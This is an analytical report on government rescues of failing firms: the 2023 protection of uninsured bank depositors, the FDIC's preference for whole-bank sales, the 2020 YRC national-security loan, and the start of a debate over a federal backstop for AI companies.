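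None of this shows whether banks made riskier loans after the certifications, and GAO's 2025 review cannot settle that either. The 18 studies it covers date from 2013 to 2023, so even the most recent could include little evidence of how banks behaved afterward. Judging by their titles, most concern deposit insurance, earlier crises or the theory of bailouts.

The closest evidence on how protecting all deposits affects lending comes from Denmark, which temporarily insured deposits without limit during the 2008 crisis. Correia and colleagues describe a study by Cucic and others, which used individual account records and found that deposits flowed disproportionately to weaker banks with riskier loans. This let those banks keep lending to less productive and riskier firms. Correia and colleagues also cite research on American states that insured deposits before the federal government did. Insured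 banks in those states expanded during a farming boom around the First World War and cut their reserves of cash and capital, then suffered heavy losses when crop prices fell.

Both results concern an explicit guarantee that covered many banks in advance, which American depositors did not receive in 2023. The results indicate what could happen if depositors came to treat certifications as routine. First Republic's depositors clearly did not do so in March 2023, although later events could have made them more likely to.

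### Was the rescue necessary?

Officials could point to improvement soon after they acted. At banks outside the largest 25, withdrawals slowed in the week after the failures and stabilised the following week, and emergency borrowing had fallen back by the end of March. On 22 March Powell told reporters that deposit flows across the banking system had stabilised over the previous week (Reuters, *Bank deposits have stabilized in last week, Powell says*, 2023).

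The Federal Reserve's lending programme began at the same time as the certifications, and GAO concluded that no one can separate their effects. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that investors perceived less risk after the Federal Reserve's support, but the certifications came the same evening, so this finding does not separate the effects either. GAO thinks the FDIC's actions likely helped prevent further instability, but that it is unclear what would have happened without the exception. Some of GAO's figures also suggest a limited shock, though they might have been worse if officials had waited. Expected stock market volatility rose less than it had on several occasions in 2022, and general financial conditions remained looser than their average since 1971.

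The main argument against the rescue is that sound banks usually survive runs. Correia and colleagues set out a simple model of when they do. A bank has cash *C*, loans with a face value of *L*, and deposits *D*. The loans will eventually repay a fraction *θ* of their face value. If every depositor waits, the bank can repay them all as long as

*θ* ≥ (*D* − *C*) / *L*

But if too many depositors leave at once, the bank runs out of cash and fails, and failure destroys a fraction *ρ* of the loans' value. A run can then bring the bank down whenever

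*θ* < (*D* − *C*) / ((1 − *ρ*)*L*)

Suppose a bank has 20 in cash, 80 in loans and 90 in deposits, and failure would destroy a tenth of the loans' value. The bank is insolvent whatever depositors do if *θ* is below 0.875. It is safe from runs of this kind if *θ* is above about 0.97, because depositors who stay will be repaid even if the others leave. Between those values, it survives if depositors stay and fails if they run. A certification prevents unnecessary failures only among banks in this middle range. A guarantee can delay the failure of a bank below the range, but it can't raise the value of the bank's loans.

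Correia and colleagues find that runs on solvent banks accounted for relatively few failures. In the decades before federal deposit insurance, the share was between 8 and 22 percent, depending on how much value failure itself destroyed. Strong banks also faced runs but seldom failed. They borrowed from other banks, raised new capital, or made a show of having cash delivered. In severe panics, banks suspended withdrawals while examiners checked which of them were sound. The banks that failed in 2023 fit the historical pattern because they had suffered large losses on their securities.

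This evidence weakens the claim that any bank, however healthy, might have been next, but it is less useful for judging how many weak banks were at risk in March 2023. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of bonds and loans across the whole industry, pushing many banks toward the middle range at once. Seay and Kimble cite an estimate by Flannery and Sorescu that roughly half of US banks would have fallen below their capital requirements if they had fully counted such losses. According to the Hoover Institution's commentary, uninsured deposits that customers could withdraw on demand had risen from about 10 percent of liabilities to more than 30 percent among banks with less than $50 billion in assets. Correia and colleagues cite research that identified runs on 22 banks during the 2023 turmoil.

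Kelly and Rose describe a narrower crisis. The six banks with the worst runs all had ties to venture capital or cryptocurrency, and five had headquarters on the West Coast. Other regional banks suffered much less. If the panic would have stayed that narrow without intervention, officials could perhaps have let uninsured depositors at SVB and Signature take losses without endangering the wider system. But most of the period they examine came after the certifications, which may have kept the panic narrow. Seay and Kimble found that the shock spread to vulnerable banks whatever business they were in.

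The older ways of surviving a run also had drawbacks. Suspending withdrawals gave examiners time but disrupted local economies, and in 2023 it would have produced the missed payrolls that officials feared. Banks did try lending to each other. On 16 March, 11 large banks placed $30 billion of uninsured deposits with First Republic, and withdrawals slowed considerably. A second run began in late April, after First Republic revealed how much it had lost, and the bank failed within a week. Correia and colleagues' review would predict this failure if the bank was deeply insolvent, as Kupiec believes. They also accept that the Great Depression may have been an exception to their general finding, because more banks failed than their earlier condition can explain. A wide enough panic may therefore bring down banks that would otherwise have survived.

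According to the summary of a May 2023 roundtable at the American Enterprise Institute, where Kupiec was one of five speakers, an ordinary resolution would have cost the insurance fund nothing because the banks had so few insured deposits. The FDIC's later figures do not quite support that. In June 2024 the agency estimated a total loss of $22.4 billion, of which $19.2 billion came from protecting uninsured depositors, so the fund would have lost about $3.2 billion anyway. Critics are still right that the exception accounts for most of the cost.

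Officials could have chosen a middle course between full protection and an ordinary resolution. Because uninsured depositors faced an average loss of only about a tenth, the FDIC could in principle have paid them most of their money on Monday and let them bear the rest, much as it did in its "modified payoff" experiment of 1983 and 1984. Most companies could then have met their payrolls, and large depositors would still have had a reason to watch their banks. But even a small loss gives depositors at other banks a reason to withdraw, since they lose little by withdrawing. Officials also had to decide before anyone knew what the banks' assets would sell for.

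Higher insurance limits for the accounts that fund payrolls might reduce that difficulty in future. In May 2023 the FDIC recommended higher coverage for business payment accounts, which firms use to pay staff and suppliers and can't easily divide among several banks. It expected this to create less moral hazard than insuring every deposit, because firms don't usually choose a payment account for its return. But banks and customers would have an incentive to disguise other deposits as payment accounts, and the change would need an act of Congress.

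## Uninsured depositors in ordinary bank failures, 1992 to 2026

Most banks that fail are much smaller than Silicon Valley Bank, and officials resolve them without a systemic-risk certification. The FDIC must then use the cheapest method of resolution, which should cause uninsured depositors to lose money fairly often. They lost money in 63 percent of failures between 1992 and 2007, but in only 6 percent between 2008 and 2022.

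*Why Have Uninsured Depositors Become De Facto Insured?* (Ohlrogge, 2025) documents this change and finds that the average cost to the FDIC also rose, from 10 percent of failed banks' assets in the earlier period to 18.2 percent in the later one. Large depositors at ordinary banks therefore had good reason to expect protection well before March 2023, so any carelessness on their part can't be blamed on certifications alone.

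### How selling a whole bank protects its depositors

When a bank fails, the FDIC usually holds an auction. A bidder may offer to take only the insured deposits, along with some or all of the assets. Uninsured depositors then share in whatever the failed bank's assets bring in. A bidder may instead offer to take the whole bank, with all its assets and deposits. The assets are normally worth less than the deposits, so the bidder asks the FDIC to pay the difference.

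After a whole-bank sale, every depositor becomes a customer of the buyer and loses nothing. The FDIC doesn't need a certification because, officially, it has just accepted the offer that costs it least. Its board usually leaves the choice to staff when the bank has less than $1 billion in assets, which was true of 88 percent of the banks that failed between 2008 and 2022.

Combining two of Ohlrogge's illustrations shows what such a sale may cost. Suppose a failed bank has 50 in insured deposits, 50 in uninsured deposits, good loans worth 50, and troubled loans worth 30. A specialist would pay 30 for the troubled loans, but an ordinary bank doesn't want them and offers only 65 for everything.

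| Method | Proceeds from the assets | Uninsured depositors receive | Cost to the FDIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the loans separately and protect only insured deposits | 80 | 40 of 50 | 10 |
| Sell the whole bank | 65 | 50 of 50 | 35 |
| Sell the loans separately and protect everyone, under a certification | 80 | 50 of 50 | 20 |

The whole-bank sale costs 25 more than the first method, but uninsured depositors gain only 10. The other 15 is lost because the troubled loans go to an owner who doesn't value them. A certification would protect the same depositors for 15 less, since the FDIC could pay them directly and sell each loan to the highest bidder.

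A whole-bank sale can still be the cheapest method, because an intact bank keeps its customers and reputation and so may be worth more than its loans. In the example, half of the deposits are uninsured, so a buyer would have to offer at least 90 to make the sale worthwhile. Ohlrogge finds that uninsured deposits make up only about 8.5 percent of deposits in a typical failed bank's last quarter. With that share, protecting only insured deposits would cost the FDIC 18.3, and a buyer would need to offer only 81.7. A fairly small benefit from keeping the bank together could then justify protecting all depositors.

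### What the change cost

Ohlrogge estimates that the FDIC spent at least $45 billion more on bank failures between 2008 and 2022, in 2023 dollars, than it would have at its earlier rate of 10 percent of the failed banks' assets. The banks that failed had $547 billion in assets and cost the insurance fund about $100 billion, compared with about $55 billion at the earlier rate. Estimates that adjust for the condition of the banks put the extra cost at $53 billion to $69 billion.

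Only about $4 billion of the increase seems to have reached uninsured depositors. They lost an average of 3.7 percent of their money in the earlier period and 0.1 percent in the later one. They had $114 billion in the banks that failed from 2008 on, so losses at the earlier rate would have been roughly $4 billion. Ohlrogge attributes the other $41 billion to inefficient resolutions, including overly generous terms for buyers. He cites Cowan and Salotti, who found that winning bidders' share prices rose about 3.2 percent more than expected.

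The $41 billion is what remains after subtracting the depositors' gain, so it would also include any losses from the crisis that Ohlrogge's method missed. The average cost also depends on whether it includes Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008 and was nearly as large as all the other banks that failed from 2008 to 2013 combined. The 18.2 percent figure appears to exclude it, in line with the FDIC's own practice. JPMorgan Chase took over Washington Mutual at no cost to the insurance fund, so including it would lower the later average to about 10 percent, the same as before 2008. One bank would then outweigh hundreds of others, which is a reasonable argument for excluding it.

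### Did the FDIC come to prefer whole-bank sales?

According to the FDIC's own history of the 2008 crisis, which Ohlrogge quotes, a whole-bank sale in which the FDIC shared later losses was by mid-2009 "often the only one offered to potential acquirers". Bidders could propose something else, but had little reason to expect the FDIC to choose it. A staff report added that senior officials considered quick sales good for long-term financial stability. Congress had deliberately excluded that consideration from the least-cost rule and reserved it for the systemic risk exception.

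Ohlrogge also examined the 38 failures between 2008 and 2022 in which uninsured depositors lost money. The FDIC's published records show only two in which it turned down a bid that would have protected them, although the agency would not confirm that those records are complete. Fraud may explain why some of the other banks attracted no such bid. Ohlrogge found evidence of serious fraud at 12 of the 38 banks, but at only 2 of 76 similar banks whose uninsured depositors lost nothing. Uninsured depositors seem to have usually lost money only when no bidder offered to protect them.

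The FDIC had favoured rescuing uninsured depositors before. They lost nothing in any failure between 1945 and 1951, when FDIC staff believed the law let them disregard cost. After Senator J. William Fulbright objected at a confirmation hearing in 1951, the FDIC agreed to start comparing the costs of its options. Losses to uninsured depositors became common again, then became less frequent, occurring in about 20 percent of failures between 1983 and 1991. The share rose to about 62 percent after Congress imposed the least-cost rule.

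The FDIC's costs also fell when the rule took effect. Ohlrogge compared the second half of 1991 with the second half of 1992, adjusting for the banks' condition, and found a drop of 7.9 percentage points. The banking crisis had not ended by then. The banks and savings institutions that failed in 1992 held a larger share of industry assets than those that failed in 2008 and 2009 combined. The drop in costs is probably his best evidence that the choice of method affects costs, though it comes from a single change in the law.

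Since 2008, outsiders have had few chances to check the FDIC's choices. Its inspector general audited the least-cost decision in at least two of the 27 failures between 2000 and 2007, but in only one of the 536 failures over the next 15 years. The FDIC also doesn't tell bidders how it estimates the cost of each offer. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) reported in January that the agency had published more information about how it sells failed banks, including template documents.

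### Other explanations

The 2008 crisis could also explain the higher costs, since it left banks with worse loans and potential buyers with less capital. Ohlrogge adjusted for several measures of both, as well as for the amounts of insured and uninsured deposits. Costs were still 12.6 percentage points higher between 2008 and 2011 than before the crisis, and 10.9 points higher between 2012 and 2022. The second figure is hard to attribute to the crisis, although far fewer banks failed in the later years of that period. The adjustments also can't capture loan problems that banks had hidden or examiners had not yet found.

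In 2023 the FDIC suggested that higher insurance limits had reduced the benefit of paying only insured depositors. The timing fits, since Congress raised the limit from $100,000 to $250,000 in 2008. Ohlrogge replies that inflation had eroded the old limit and that the amount of insured deposits in failed banks did not change much. Most of the fall in depositor losses also remains unexplained after he adjusts for deposits.

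The FDIC may also have lacked the staff to sell banks in pieces. Its resolution division had only 219 employees in 2007 and took three years to reach 2,110. A staff shortage could explain why whole-bank sales became standard, but not why they remained so once the agency had enough staff. They might have continued out of habit, or because of a misleading comparison, since the FDIC was using the other methods mostly for banks that nobody wanted. Between 2008 and 2011, failures in which uninsured depositors lost money cost the FDIC 36 percent of assets, compared with 11.3 percent before the crisis. Staff who took the higher figure as typical would have concluded that whole-bank sales were cheaper.

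Political pressure seems less likely to have driven the change. Twelve banks with more than $1 billion in assets failed after 2007 and left their uninsured depositors with losses. At IndyMac, which had $42 billion in assets, those depositors recovered only half of their uninsured money. Officials could have sought a certification for any of these banks but did not.

Ohlrogge calls the evidence circumstantial in his article and concludes that a preference for rescuing depositors is the best explanation. But in an interview for NYU Law's *When banks fail, who really pays?*, he said it was "pretty clear, in my opinion," that the FDIC had not followed the law. The newspaper columnist Peter Coy, discussing an earlier version of the study in *When Banks Fail, Why Do We Keep Bailing Out Uninsured Depositors?* (2024), had the impression that FDIC staff believe they are complying. Both could be right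 if the staff sincerely compare costs but use estimates that favour whole-bank sales.

The FDIC now defends quick sales partly on grounds of cost. Travis Hill, who became acting chairman in January 2025, has compared a failed bank to a "melting ice cube" because it loses customers and value while the FDIC looks for a buyer. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank both lost deposits after reopening as bridge banks, according to American Banker's *FDIC resolution shift favors speed; critics warn of costs*. This is a good argument against running a failed bank for weeks, but a weaker one against Ohlrogge's preferred method, in which a buyer takes the deposits and good loans at once and the FDIC keeps the rest to sell later.

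### Do large depositors still watch their banks?

Ohlrogge finds that failing banks typically lose about half or more of their uninsured deposits before they close. Ohlrogge also reports, in a summary of an earlier version of the study, that the decline begins about four years before failure and is steeper than at surviving banks of similar size. Many large depositors evidently notice trouble, or at least respond to something that accompanies it.

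These results combine about 30 years of failures, so they don't show whether depositors became less watchful after 2008. Ohlrogge thinks they plausibly did. Between 2010 and 2022, uninsured money flowed into banks, which put much of it into long-term government-backed securities. Those securities rose from 12 to 21 percent of banks' assets. More cautious depositors might have kept their money elsewhere, leaving banks with fewer securities to lose value when interest rates rose. But low interest rates gave depositors little reason to move their money, and Ohlrogge does not test how much each explanation contributed.

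The economist Lawrence White (2023) draws a different lesson from Silicon Valley Bank, arguing that large depositors don't care about a bank's risks until the last minute, so insuring all their money would weaken market discipline only a little. The gradual withdrawals that Ohlrogge observed are evidence against this as a general claim, even if it describes Silicon Valley Bank fairly well.

### A bank in Oklahoma

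Uninsured depositors still lose money in some failures. On 18 October 2024, a federal regulator closed First National Bank of Lindsay, a single-office bank in Oklahoma, after finding false records and signs of fraud. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2024), the bank had reported $107.8 million in assets and $97.5 million in deposits, of which about $7.1 million exceeded the insurance limit. A nearby bank took over only the insured deposits. The FDIC gave uninsured depositors access to half of their uninsured money and said they might receive more as it sold the bank's assets.

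Those depositors were therefore missing about $3.6 million at first. The insurance fund faced a much larger loss of $42.3 million, according to the Treasury inspector general's *Failed Bank Limited Review of First National Bank of Lindsay* (2025). The two figures are consistent because US law ranks insured and uninsured deposits equally. The FDIC pays insured depositors in full and takes over their claims, so it expected to lose a little under half of what it had paid out.

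The failure fits the pattern Ohlrogge found, in which fraud often accompanies depositor losses. It also compares awkwardly with the rescue of uninsured depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, who would have faced an average loss of about a tenth without a certification. Depositors in Lindsay faced a loss of up to half, but nobody could plausibly have argued that their bank's failure threatened the national economy.

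### Deposits moved to the largest banks

The events of March 2023 gave large depositors a reason to compare how safe their money was at different banks. *Flight to Safety in the Regional Bank Stress of 2023* (Caglio, Dlugosz and Rezende, 2024) uses confidential weekly data from banks that hold about 80 percent of the industry's assets. In the week ending 15 March, deposits grew about 3 percentage points faster at banks with at least $250 billion in assets than at banks with less than $100 billion. After First Republic failed in May, the gap was about 2 percentage points. In a normal week, deposits at the average bank changed by less than 0.1 percent.

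Caglio and her co-authors found no sign that large banks attracted this money by raising their interest rates relative to other banks. However, they studied rates advertised for $10,000 accounts. A company with millions to deposit can often negotiate its own rate, so the finding is less conclusive for the customers who matter most here.

In separate monthly data on banks with at least $100 billion in assets, uninsured deposits at the global systemically important banks rose relative to the other banks in March, while insured deposits fell. This is good evidence that depositors were looking for safety, since fully insured customers had no need to move. Nonfinancial companies drove most of the shift. The difference in uninsured deposits lasted at least until June, despite the certifications and the Federal Reserve's new lending programme.

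Large banks gained more deposits even after Caglio and colleagues adjusted for differences in soundness, measured by each bank's reliance on uninsured deposits and its capital after unrealised losses on securities. They conclude that stricter supervision and a belief that these banks were too big to fail both contributed, but their method can't separate the two. Other differences, such as a wider range of customers, may also have reassured depositors. The certifications came in the middle of the week with the largest shift, so weekly figures can't show whether officials' decision slowed or encouraged the movement.

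An earlier version, *Flight to Safety in the Regional Bank Crisis of 2023*, followed the consequences for longer and found that the banks that lost the most deposits in March had not recovered them by the end of July. Their lending, especially for homes, grew more slowly, and the banks that had gained deposits did not lend more to compensate. Weak banks might have cut their lending anyway, so the lost deposits may explain only part of the slowdown.

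### How uneven protection entrenches large banks

Uneven protection can help large banks even if no manager takes more risk. Suppose a company has $10 million of uninsured money and can choose between two equally sound banks, one large and one small. Each has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If its bank failed without a rescue, the company would lose 20 percent of its money. The company estimates the chance of a rescue at 95 percent for the large bank and 20 percent for the small one.

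The company's expected loss is $1,000 a year at the large bank and $16,000 at the small one. To keep the account, the small bank must pay an extra $15,000 a year in interest, or 0.15 percentage points. On $1 billion of such deposits, the extra interest is $1.5 million a year. The large bank can use its cheaper funding to undercut the small one on loans, buy competitors or keep the profit. As the large bank grows, a rescue becomes more likely and its advantage increases.

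The difference matters much more in a panic. If the chance of failure rises to 10 percent at both banks, the small bank would have to pay an extra 1.5 percentage points in interest. Few small banks could afford that for long, and a worried finance director might move the money without asking for a better rate. The large bank would gain deposits without raising its rates, much as Caglio and colleagues observed.

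This result depends on the company's beliefs, which may be wrong. Most small banks that failed after 2007 were sold whole, so their uninsured depositors were much safer than the example's 20 percent figure implies. Uninsured depositors also did not abandon smaller banks before 2023. Ohlrogge reports that the uninsured share at banks with less than $50 billion in assets rose from 18.5 percent in 2013 to 30.2 percent in 2022. The advantage of large banks may therefore be modest in calm periods and appear mainly when depositors become frightened. A whole-bank sale requires a willing buyer, which is harder to count on when many banks are in trouble.

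Resolving a failed bank can also make a large bank larger. The law professor Art Wilmarth told American Banker that weekend sales to big banks would worsen the too-big-to-fail problem and reduce competition in local markets. The sale of First Republic, for example, enlarged JPMorgan Chase, which people already expected the government to save.

### What Congress has done

Congress has responded to the 2023 failures mainly by requiring more information. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 905 of Public Law 119-101 requires the regulator to report on its own supervision and widens the review that GAO must carry out after officials use the systemic risk exception. These duties apply when officials certify a systemic risk, so they reveal little about the whole-bank sales that protect depositors in most other failures. They might make such a sale slightly more attractive to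 officials who want to avoid an inquiry.

Ohlrogge proposes that GAO regularly audit the FDIC's least-cost decisions. The 1991 law required such audits, but Congress dropped the requirement in 1996. He also suggests an auction in which banks bid only for insured deposits and whatever assets they want. The winner could repay uninsured depositors with its own money, but would do so only if keeping them as customers was worth the expense.

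Other proposals would raise the limit on deposit insurance. In March 2023 Representative Ro Khanna and other lawmakers discussed raising it temporarily for transaction accounts, which businesses use for everyday payments. That July, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for a higher limit at smaller banks, arguing that the government would protect JPMorgan's depositors without limit anyway. Higher coverage would reduce the largest banks' advantage, but it would also remove some of large depositors' remaining reasons to monitor small banks.

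Ohlrogge prefers charging large banks more for deposit insurance, or making them issue more debt that absorbs losses before depositors do. He also favors ranking insured deposits ahead of uninsured ones, as European countries generally do, and estimates that this could have saved the insurance fund another $10 billion. Uninsured depositors would then lose more in a failure and have a stronger reason to be careful. But if they still expected the government to rescue the largest banks, many could protect themselves by moving their money to those banks.

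The Least Cost Exception provision in the Main Street Capital Access Act, which the House has passed, addresses concentration more directly by letting the FDIC pass over the largest banks when it sells a failed bank. The insurance fund would cover any extra cost, and uninsured depositors could still be protected in full if a smaller buyer took all the deposits.

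## The 2020 national-security loan to the trucking company YRC

Officials have also used emergency certifications to support companies outside finance. In July 2020 the US Treasury lent $700 million to YRC Worldwide, a trucking company close to bankruptcy, after the Secretary of Defense certified that it was critical to national security. The argument for the loan was that YRC was too important to fail, not that its collapse would cause a financial panic. A firm is called too important to fail when people expect the government to rescue it, whatever its size, because the state or the economy depends on what it supplies.

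### A fund for critical businesses

The CARES Act, the pandemic relief law of March 2020, set aside up to $17 billion for loans to businesses "critical to maintaining national security". Congress did not define the phrase, so Treasury wrote its own definition two weeks later. The Congressional Oversight Commission (2020), a panel Congress created to monitor the money, describes three ways to qualify. A company could hold a defence contract with the highest priority rating, or a top-secret clearance for its facilities. If it had neither, it could ask the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence to certify it as critical, and the Treasury Secretary would then make the final decision.

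Anyone with access to the records could check a contract rating or a clearance, but a certification depended on judgement. The Defense Department told the Commission that it considered five criteria, of which only two were binding. The company had to supply the department, directly or as a subcontractor, and it could not have Chinese or Russian owners. Few American suppliers would have failed either test. The department also considered whether other firms could supply the same thing, whether it was an ordinary commercial product, and whether the company was receiving other pandemic aid, but none of these could disqualify an applicant.

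The systemic risk exception for banks is much more demanding than the test for a national-security loan, because officials must weigh the likely harm with and without the exception. The Defense Department did not have to make that comparison for a loan. When the Commission asked the department whether it had spoken to YRC's creditors, it replied that this went beyond "the single question put to the DoD", which was whether the company was critical.

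Treasury had received 74 applications by late August 2020. It eventually made 11 loans totaling $735.9 million, about 4 percent of the fund, and YRC received 95 percent of the amount lent. The other ten borrowers had between 6 and 172 employees. By October the Defense Department had certified 20 companies, so at least nine certified companies never received a loan.

### A company already in trouble

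YRC was the country's fifth-largest trucking company, with about 30,000 employees. It specialised in less-than-truckload shipping, which combines small cargoes from several customers on one trailer. Its credit rating had been below investment grade for more than a decade. In 2009, close to bankruptcy, it planned to seek $1 billion in federal aid, then reached a deal with its banks, according to a report by the Congressional Oversight Commission (2023). In September 2019 it refinanced a $600 million loan at 7.5 percentage points above LIBOR, then a standard benchmark interest rate.

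YRC's shipments fell by almost 30 percent between 13 March and 10 April 2020. In May it warned of "substantial doubt" that it could stay in business without government help or a steadier economy. It had fallen behind on health insurance payments, and its main insurer told 12,000 employees that their cover would end on 5 July. Treasury expected the loss of cover to lead to a strike by 25,000 union members, and then to bankruptcy.

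YRC passed all three parts of Treasury's credit test for these loans. But two of the parts measured the company's debts against its adjusted earnings for 2019, so they showed little about its condition in the summer of 2020.

### Three recommendations in two months

YRC applied on 29 April. Defense Department officials initially told Treasury that they planned to recommend certification, although their department's analysis indicated that other trucking companies could take over YRC's government work. They then decided to recommend against it because the Justice Department was suing YRC for allegedly overbilling the Defense Department for years. One day after learning of this reversal, Treasury requested an urgent call with the Secretary of Defense, Mark Esper. The call took place on 26 June, and Esper certified YRC the same day. The Congressional Oversight Commission reconstructed these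 events from both departments' documents. YRC settled the lawsuit in 2022 for $6.8 million without admitting liability.

Treasury announced the loan on 1 July and signed it on 7 July. In September it told the Commission that it had relied on Esper's certification, and referred questions about the reasoning behind it to the Defense Department, which did not answer until late October. The Commission called the delay "inexcusable". The timing of the call suggests that Treasury helped obtain the certification it later cited as its reason for approving the loan, though Esper may have had his own reasons.

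In April 2022, staff of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis went further, alleging that political appointees had overruled career defence officials and that the loan violated the CARES Act, according to CCJ's *Yellow Corporation responds to Rep. Clyburn's staff report*. The documents the Commission described support the claim that Esper acted against his officials' latest advice. But those officials had changed their minds because of the lawsuit, not because they had decided YRC was unimportant.

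YRC also spent $570,000 on lobbying in 2020, after spending nothing in 2019. Its lobbyists contacted several of the officials involved in the certification and suggested that they were in close touch with the White House. Members of Congress from both parties wrote to Treasury on the company's behalf. None of this proves that lobbying secured the loan, since a company facing bankruptcy would probably lobby whether or not it worked.

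### Was YRC critical?

Officials relied mainly on the claim that YRC carried 68 percent of the Defense Department's less-than-truckload freight, including food and electronics for military bases. The department did not normally track this share, because YRC worked as a subcontractor to another logistics firm. The figure came from a single request for data after YRC applied for the loan. The Commission could not confirm it, and its twelfth report put the likely share between 20 and 40 percent, according to FreightWaves' *Oversight panel says Yellow increased lobbying efforts ahead of $700M loan*.

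Even the higher figure would not have shown that the military needed YRC, because a supplier's share of the work is a poor guide to how quickly others could take it over. The same problem affects claims that AI companies are critical to national security. The Defense Department named five other carriers it could use, including FedEx and UPS. It told the Congressional Oversight Commission that it had not asked any of them whether they could replace YRC and had no contingency plan for YRC's failure. YRC had long been in trouble, so this would have been a serious oversight if the company had been indispensable. Officials probably had not thought of it as indispensable until it asked for money.

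Treasury had a better argument about timing. YRC served more than 200,000 corporate customers and was the leading carrier for the Department of Homeland Security. If it had closed suddenly in July 2020, all those customers would have needed other carriers at once, during a pandemic, and the military would have had to compete with them for space. But this argument was largely about the wider economy. Saving the company also may not have been the best way to protect military deliveries, since officials could have tried to reserve space with other carriers.

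### Who gained from the terms

The loan had two parts, $300 million for overdue bills and running costs and $400 million for new tractors and trailers. Treasury also received 29.6 percent of the company's shares. The Commission objected to nearly every term.

| Term | Treasury's case | The Commission's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Interest of 3.5 points above LIBOR | The Federal Reserve's pandemic loans to businesses charged 3 points | YRC's 2019 loan had charged 7.5 points |
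| Collateral | YRC's spare assets and new vehicles would be worth $866 million, or 124 percent of the loan | Treasury ranked behind other lenders on most of the assets |
| Shares | With interest, they could bring a return of more than 12 percent a year | They could become worthless if YRC failed |
| $400 million for vehicles | The pandemic had stopped YRC from buying them | YRC had already planned the purchases, so they were not a coronavirus loss |

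The interest rate is the clearest sign of a subsidy. At the margin on its 2019 loan, YRC would have paid up to $28 million a year more once it had borrowed the full amount. Treasury valued its YRC shares at about $40 million in July 2020 and $67 million in September, or roughly one and a half to two and a half years of that discount. The true discount was probably larger, because YRC's 2019 lenders had a stronger claim on its assets and had lent before the pandemic.

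YRC's existing shareholders kept about 70 percent of the company, whereas Continental Illinois's had lost almost everything. The shares held by YRC's directors and senior officers were worth $4.2 million in March 2020 and $16.1 million a year later, even though they held fewer shares by then. Share prices generally recovered over that year, so the loan accounts for only part of the gain. But the directors and officers would probably have lost most of their investment in a bankruptcy.

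### Bankruptcy and repayment

YRC renamed itself Yellow in 2021. It stopped operating on 30 July 2023 and filed for bankruptcy a week later. The company blamed its union for blocking a reorganisation, a charge the union called baseless, according to Trucking Dive. By then Yellow had repaid just $230 of the principal, which was not due until September 2024. (Fortune (2023) reported the figure as $230 million.)

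Treasury nevertheless recovered the whole loan. Its *Report Under Section 4026(b)(1)(C) of the CARES Act* (2026) records that Yellow's bankruptcy estate finished repaying the loan on 5 February 2024. Treasury received $737.0 million in principal, which included some unpaid interest added to the original $700 million, and $114.0 million in cash interest, for a total of about $851 million.

The money came mainly from land and buildings. A court approved the sale of 130 of Yellow's shipping centres for $1.88 billion, enough to cover the company's $1.2 billion of earlier debts, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Bankrupt Trucking Company Yellow Approved for $1.88 Billion Real Estate Sale*. In 2020 Treasury had used an appraised value of $735.1 million for the real estate pledged to YRC's lenders. If the property had sold for close to that amount, Treasury would have been in a much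 weaker position, as the Commission had feared. As with the bank guarantees of 2008, repayment does not show that the government charged enough for the risk.

Yellow estimated that Treasury's shares were worth about $72 million when it repaid the loan, according to Transport Topics' *Yellow Repays $700M COVID-Era Treasury Loan Plus Interest*. Yellow's liquidation plan took effect on 1 July 2026. It pays shareholders only after unsecured creditors have been paid in full with interest, according to FINRA's *Uniform Practice Advisory (UPC #57-26)* (2026). Any shares that Treasury still held by then could prove worthless.

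Of the other ten companies, seven repaid their loans. One went bankrupt after borrowing about $1.05 million, and Treasury recovered $17,601 of the principal. The remaining two were in default in August 2026 and owed about $6.4 million between them.

The loan postponed YRC's failure by three years. The delay may have helped its customers, who could probably cope with a large carrier's closure more easily in 2023 than in the first summer of the pandemic. The government did not rescue the company a second time, which suggests that officials no longer thought the country depended on it.

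### Importance as something to compete for

The case is poor evidence that the prospect of rescue makes firms take more risk. YRC's finances had been weak for more than a decade when Congress created the fund, and few companies could have planned for a pandemic or for a loan programme that did not yet exist. YRC's lenders also charged it a high interest rate in 2019, which they would have had little reason to do if they had expected the government to repay them. YRC had planned to seek federal aid in 2009, but it never applied, and one abandoned plan is little evidence of how it ran its business over the next ten years.

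The loan could still have encouraged other large employers with government contracts to expect help, but it seems to have had little effect on Yellow's own investors. In the days before the shutdown, a hedge fund became the company's largest shareholder. The fund was betting that Yellow's terminals and other assets would sell for more than the company's debts, according to FreightWaves' *Judge Oks Yellow Corp.'s final liquidation plan*, so it was not counting on another rescue.

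There is much better evidence that a loosely defined certification can help a weak firm. A healthy company can usually borrow elsewhere, so a fund like this one attracts companies that cannot. Those companies have the most to gain from persuading officials that they are important. This could encourage firms to seek government work or hire lobbyists, even if it never leads them to take more financial risk. It also gives them a reason to stay hard to replace.

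The Commission's 2023 report recommended that Congress define which businesses are critical to national security and limit officials' discretion, according to Land Line's *Congressional report*. Overdrive's *Yellow shouldn't have received $700M COVID bailout, Congressional report says* (2023) adds that the Commission proposed restricting such loans to companies that were financially sound before the emergency. That restriction would probably have excluded YRC, and would give other suppliers a reason to stay sound. But if a supplier were irreplaceable, officials would be tempted to waive the rule in a crisis, just as they are tempted to break a promise not to rescue banks.

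A government's refusal to rescue a supplier would be easier to believe if it had a plan for replacing that supplier. The special inspector general for pandemic recovery (SIGPR) recommended that Treasury prepare a contingency plan for future lending programmes. The Defense Department arguably also needed a plan to move its freight to other carriers. With such a plan, officials could have let YRC fail without putting military deliveries at risk.

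## The dispute over a government backstop for AI companies

YRC's defenders argued that the armed forces depended on it. People now make similar claims about frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) and the firms that supply their chips and data centres. These companies are investing enormous sums, increasingly with borrowed money, and officials may have to decide whether to let one of them fail. The certifications in US banking law would be little use, because one applies to insured banks and the other to financial companies. A rescue would probably need a new law or a special fund like the one that lent to YRC.

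### The remarks of November 2025

The dispute began in early November 2025, when Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer of OpenAI, suggested to the *Wall Street Journal* that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure, meaning a promise to absorb some of any losses. She cited AI's importance to the economy and the need to stay ahead of China, according to the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report by Matthew Scherer that opposes any rescue. She took the remark back after a public outcry.

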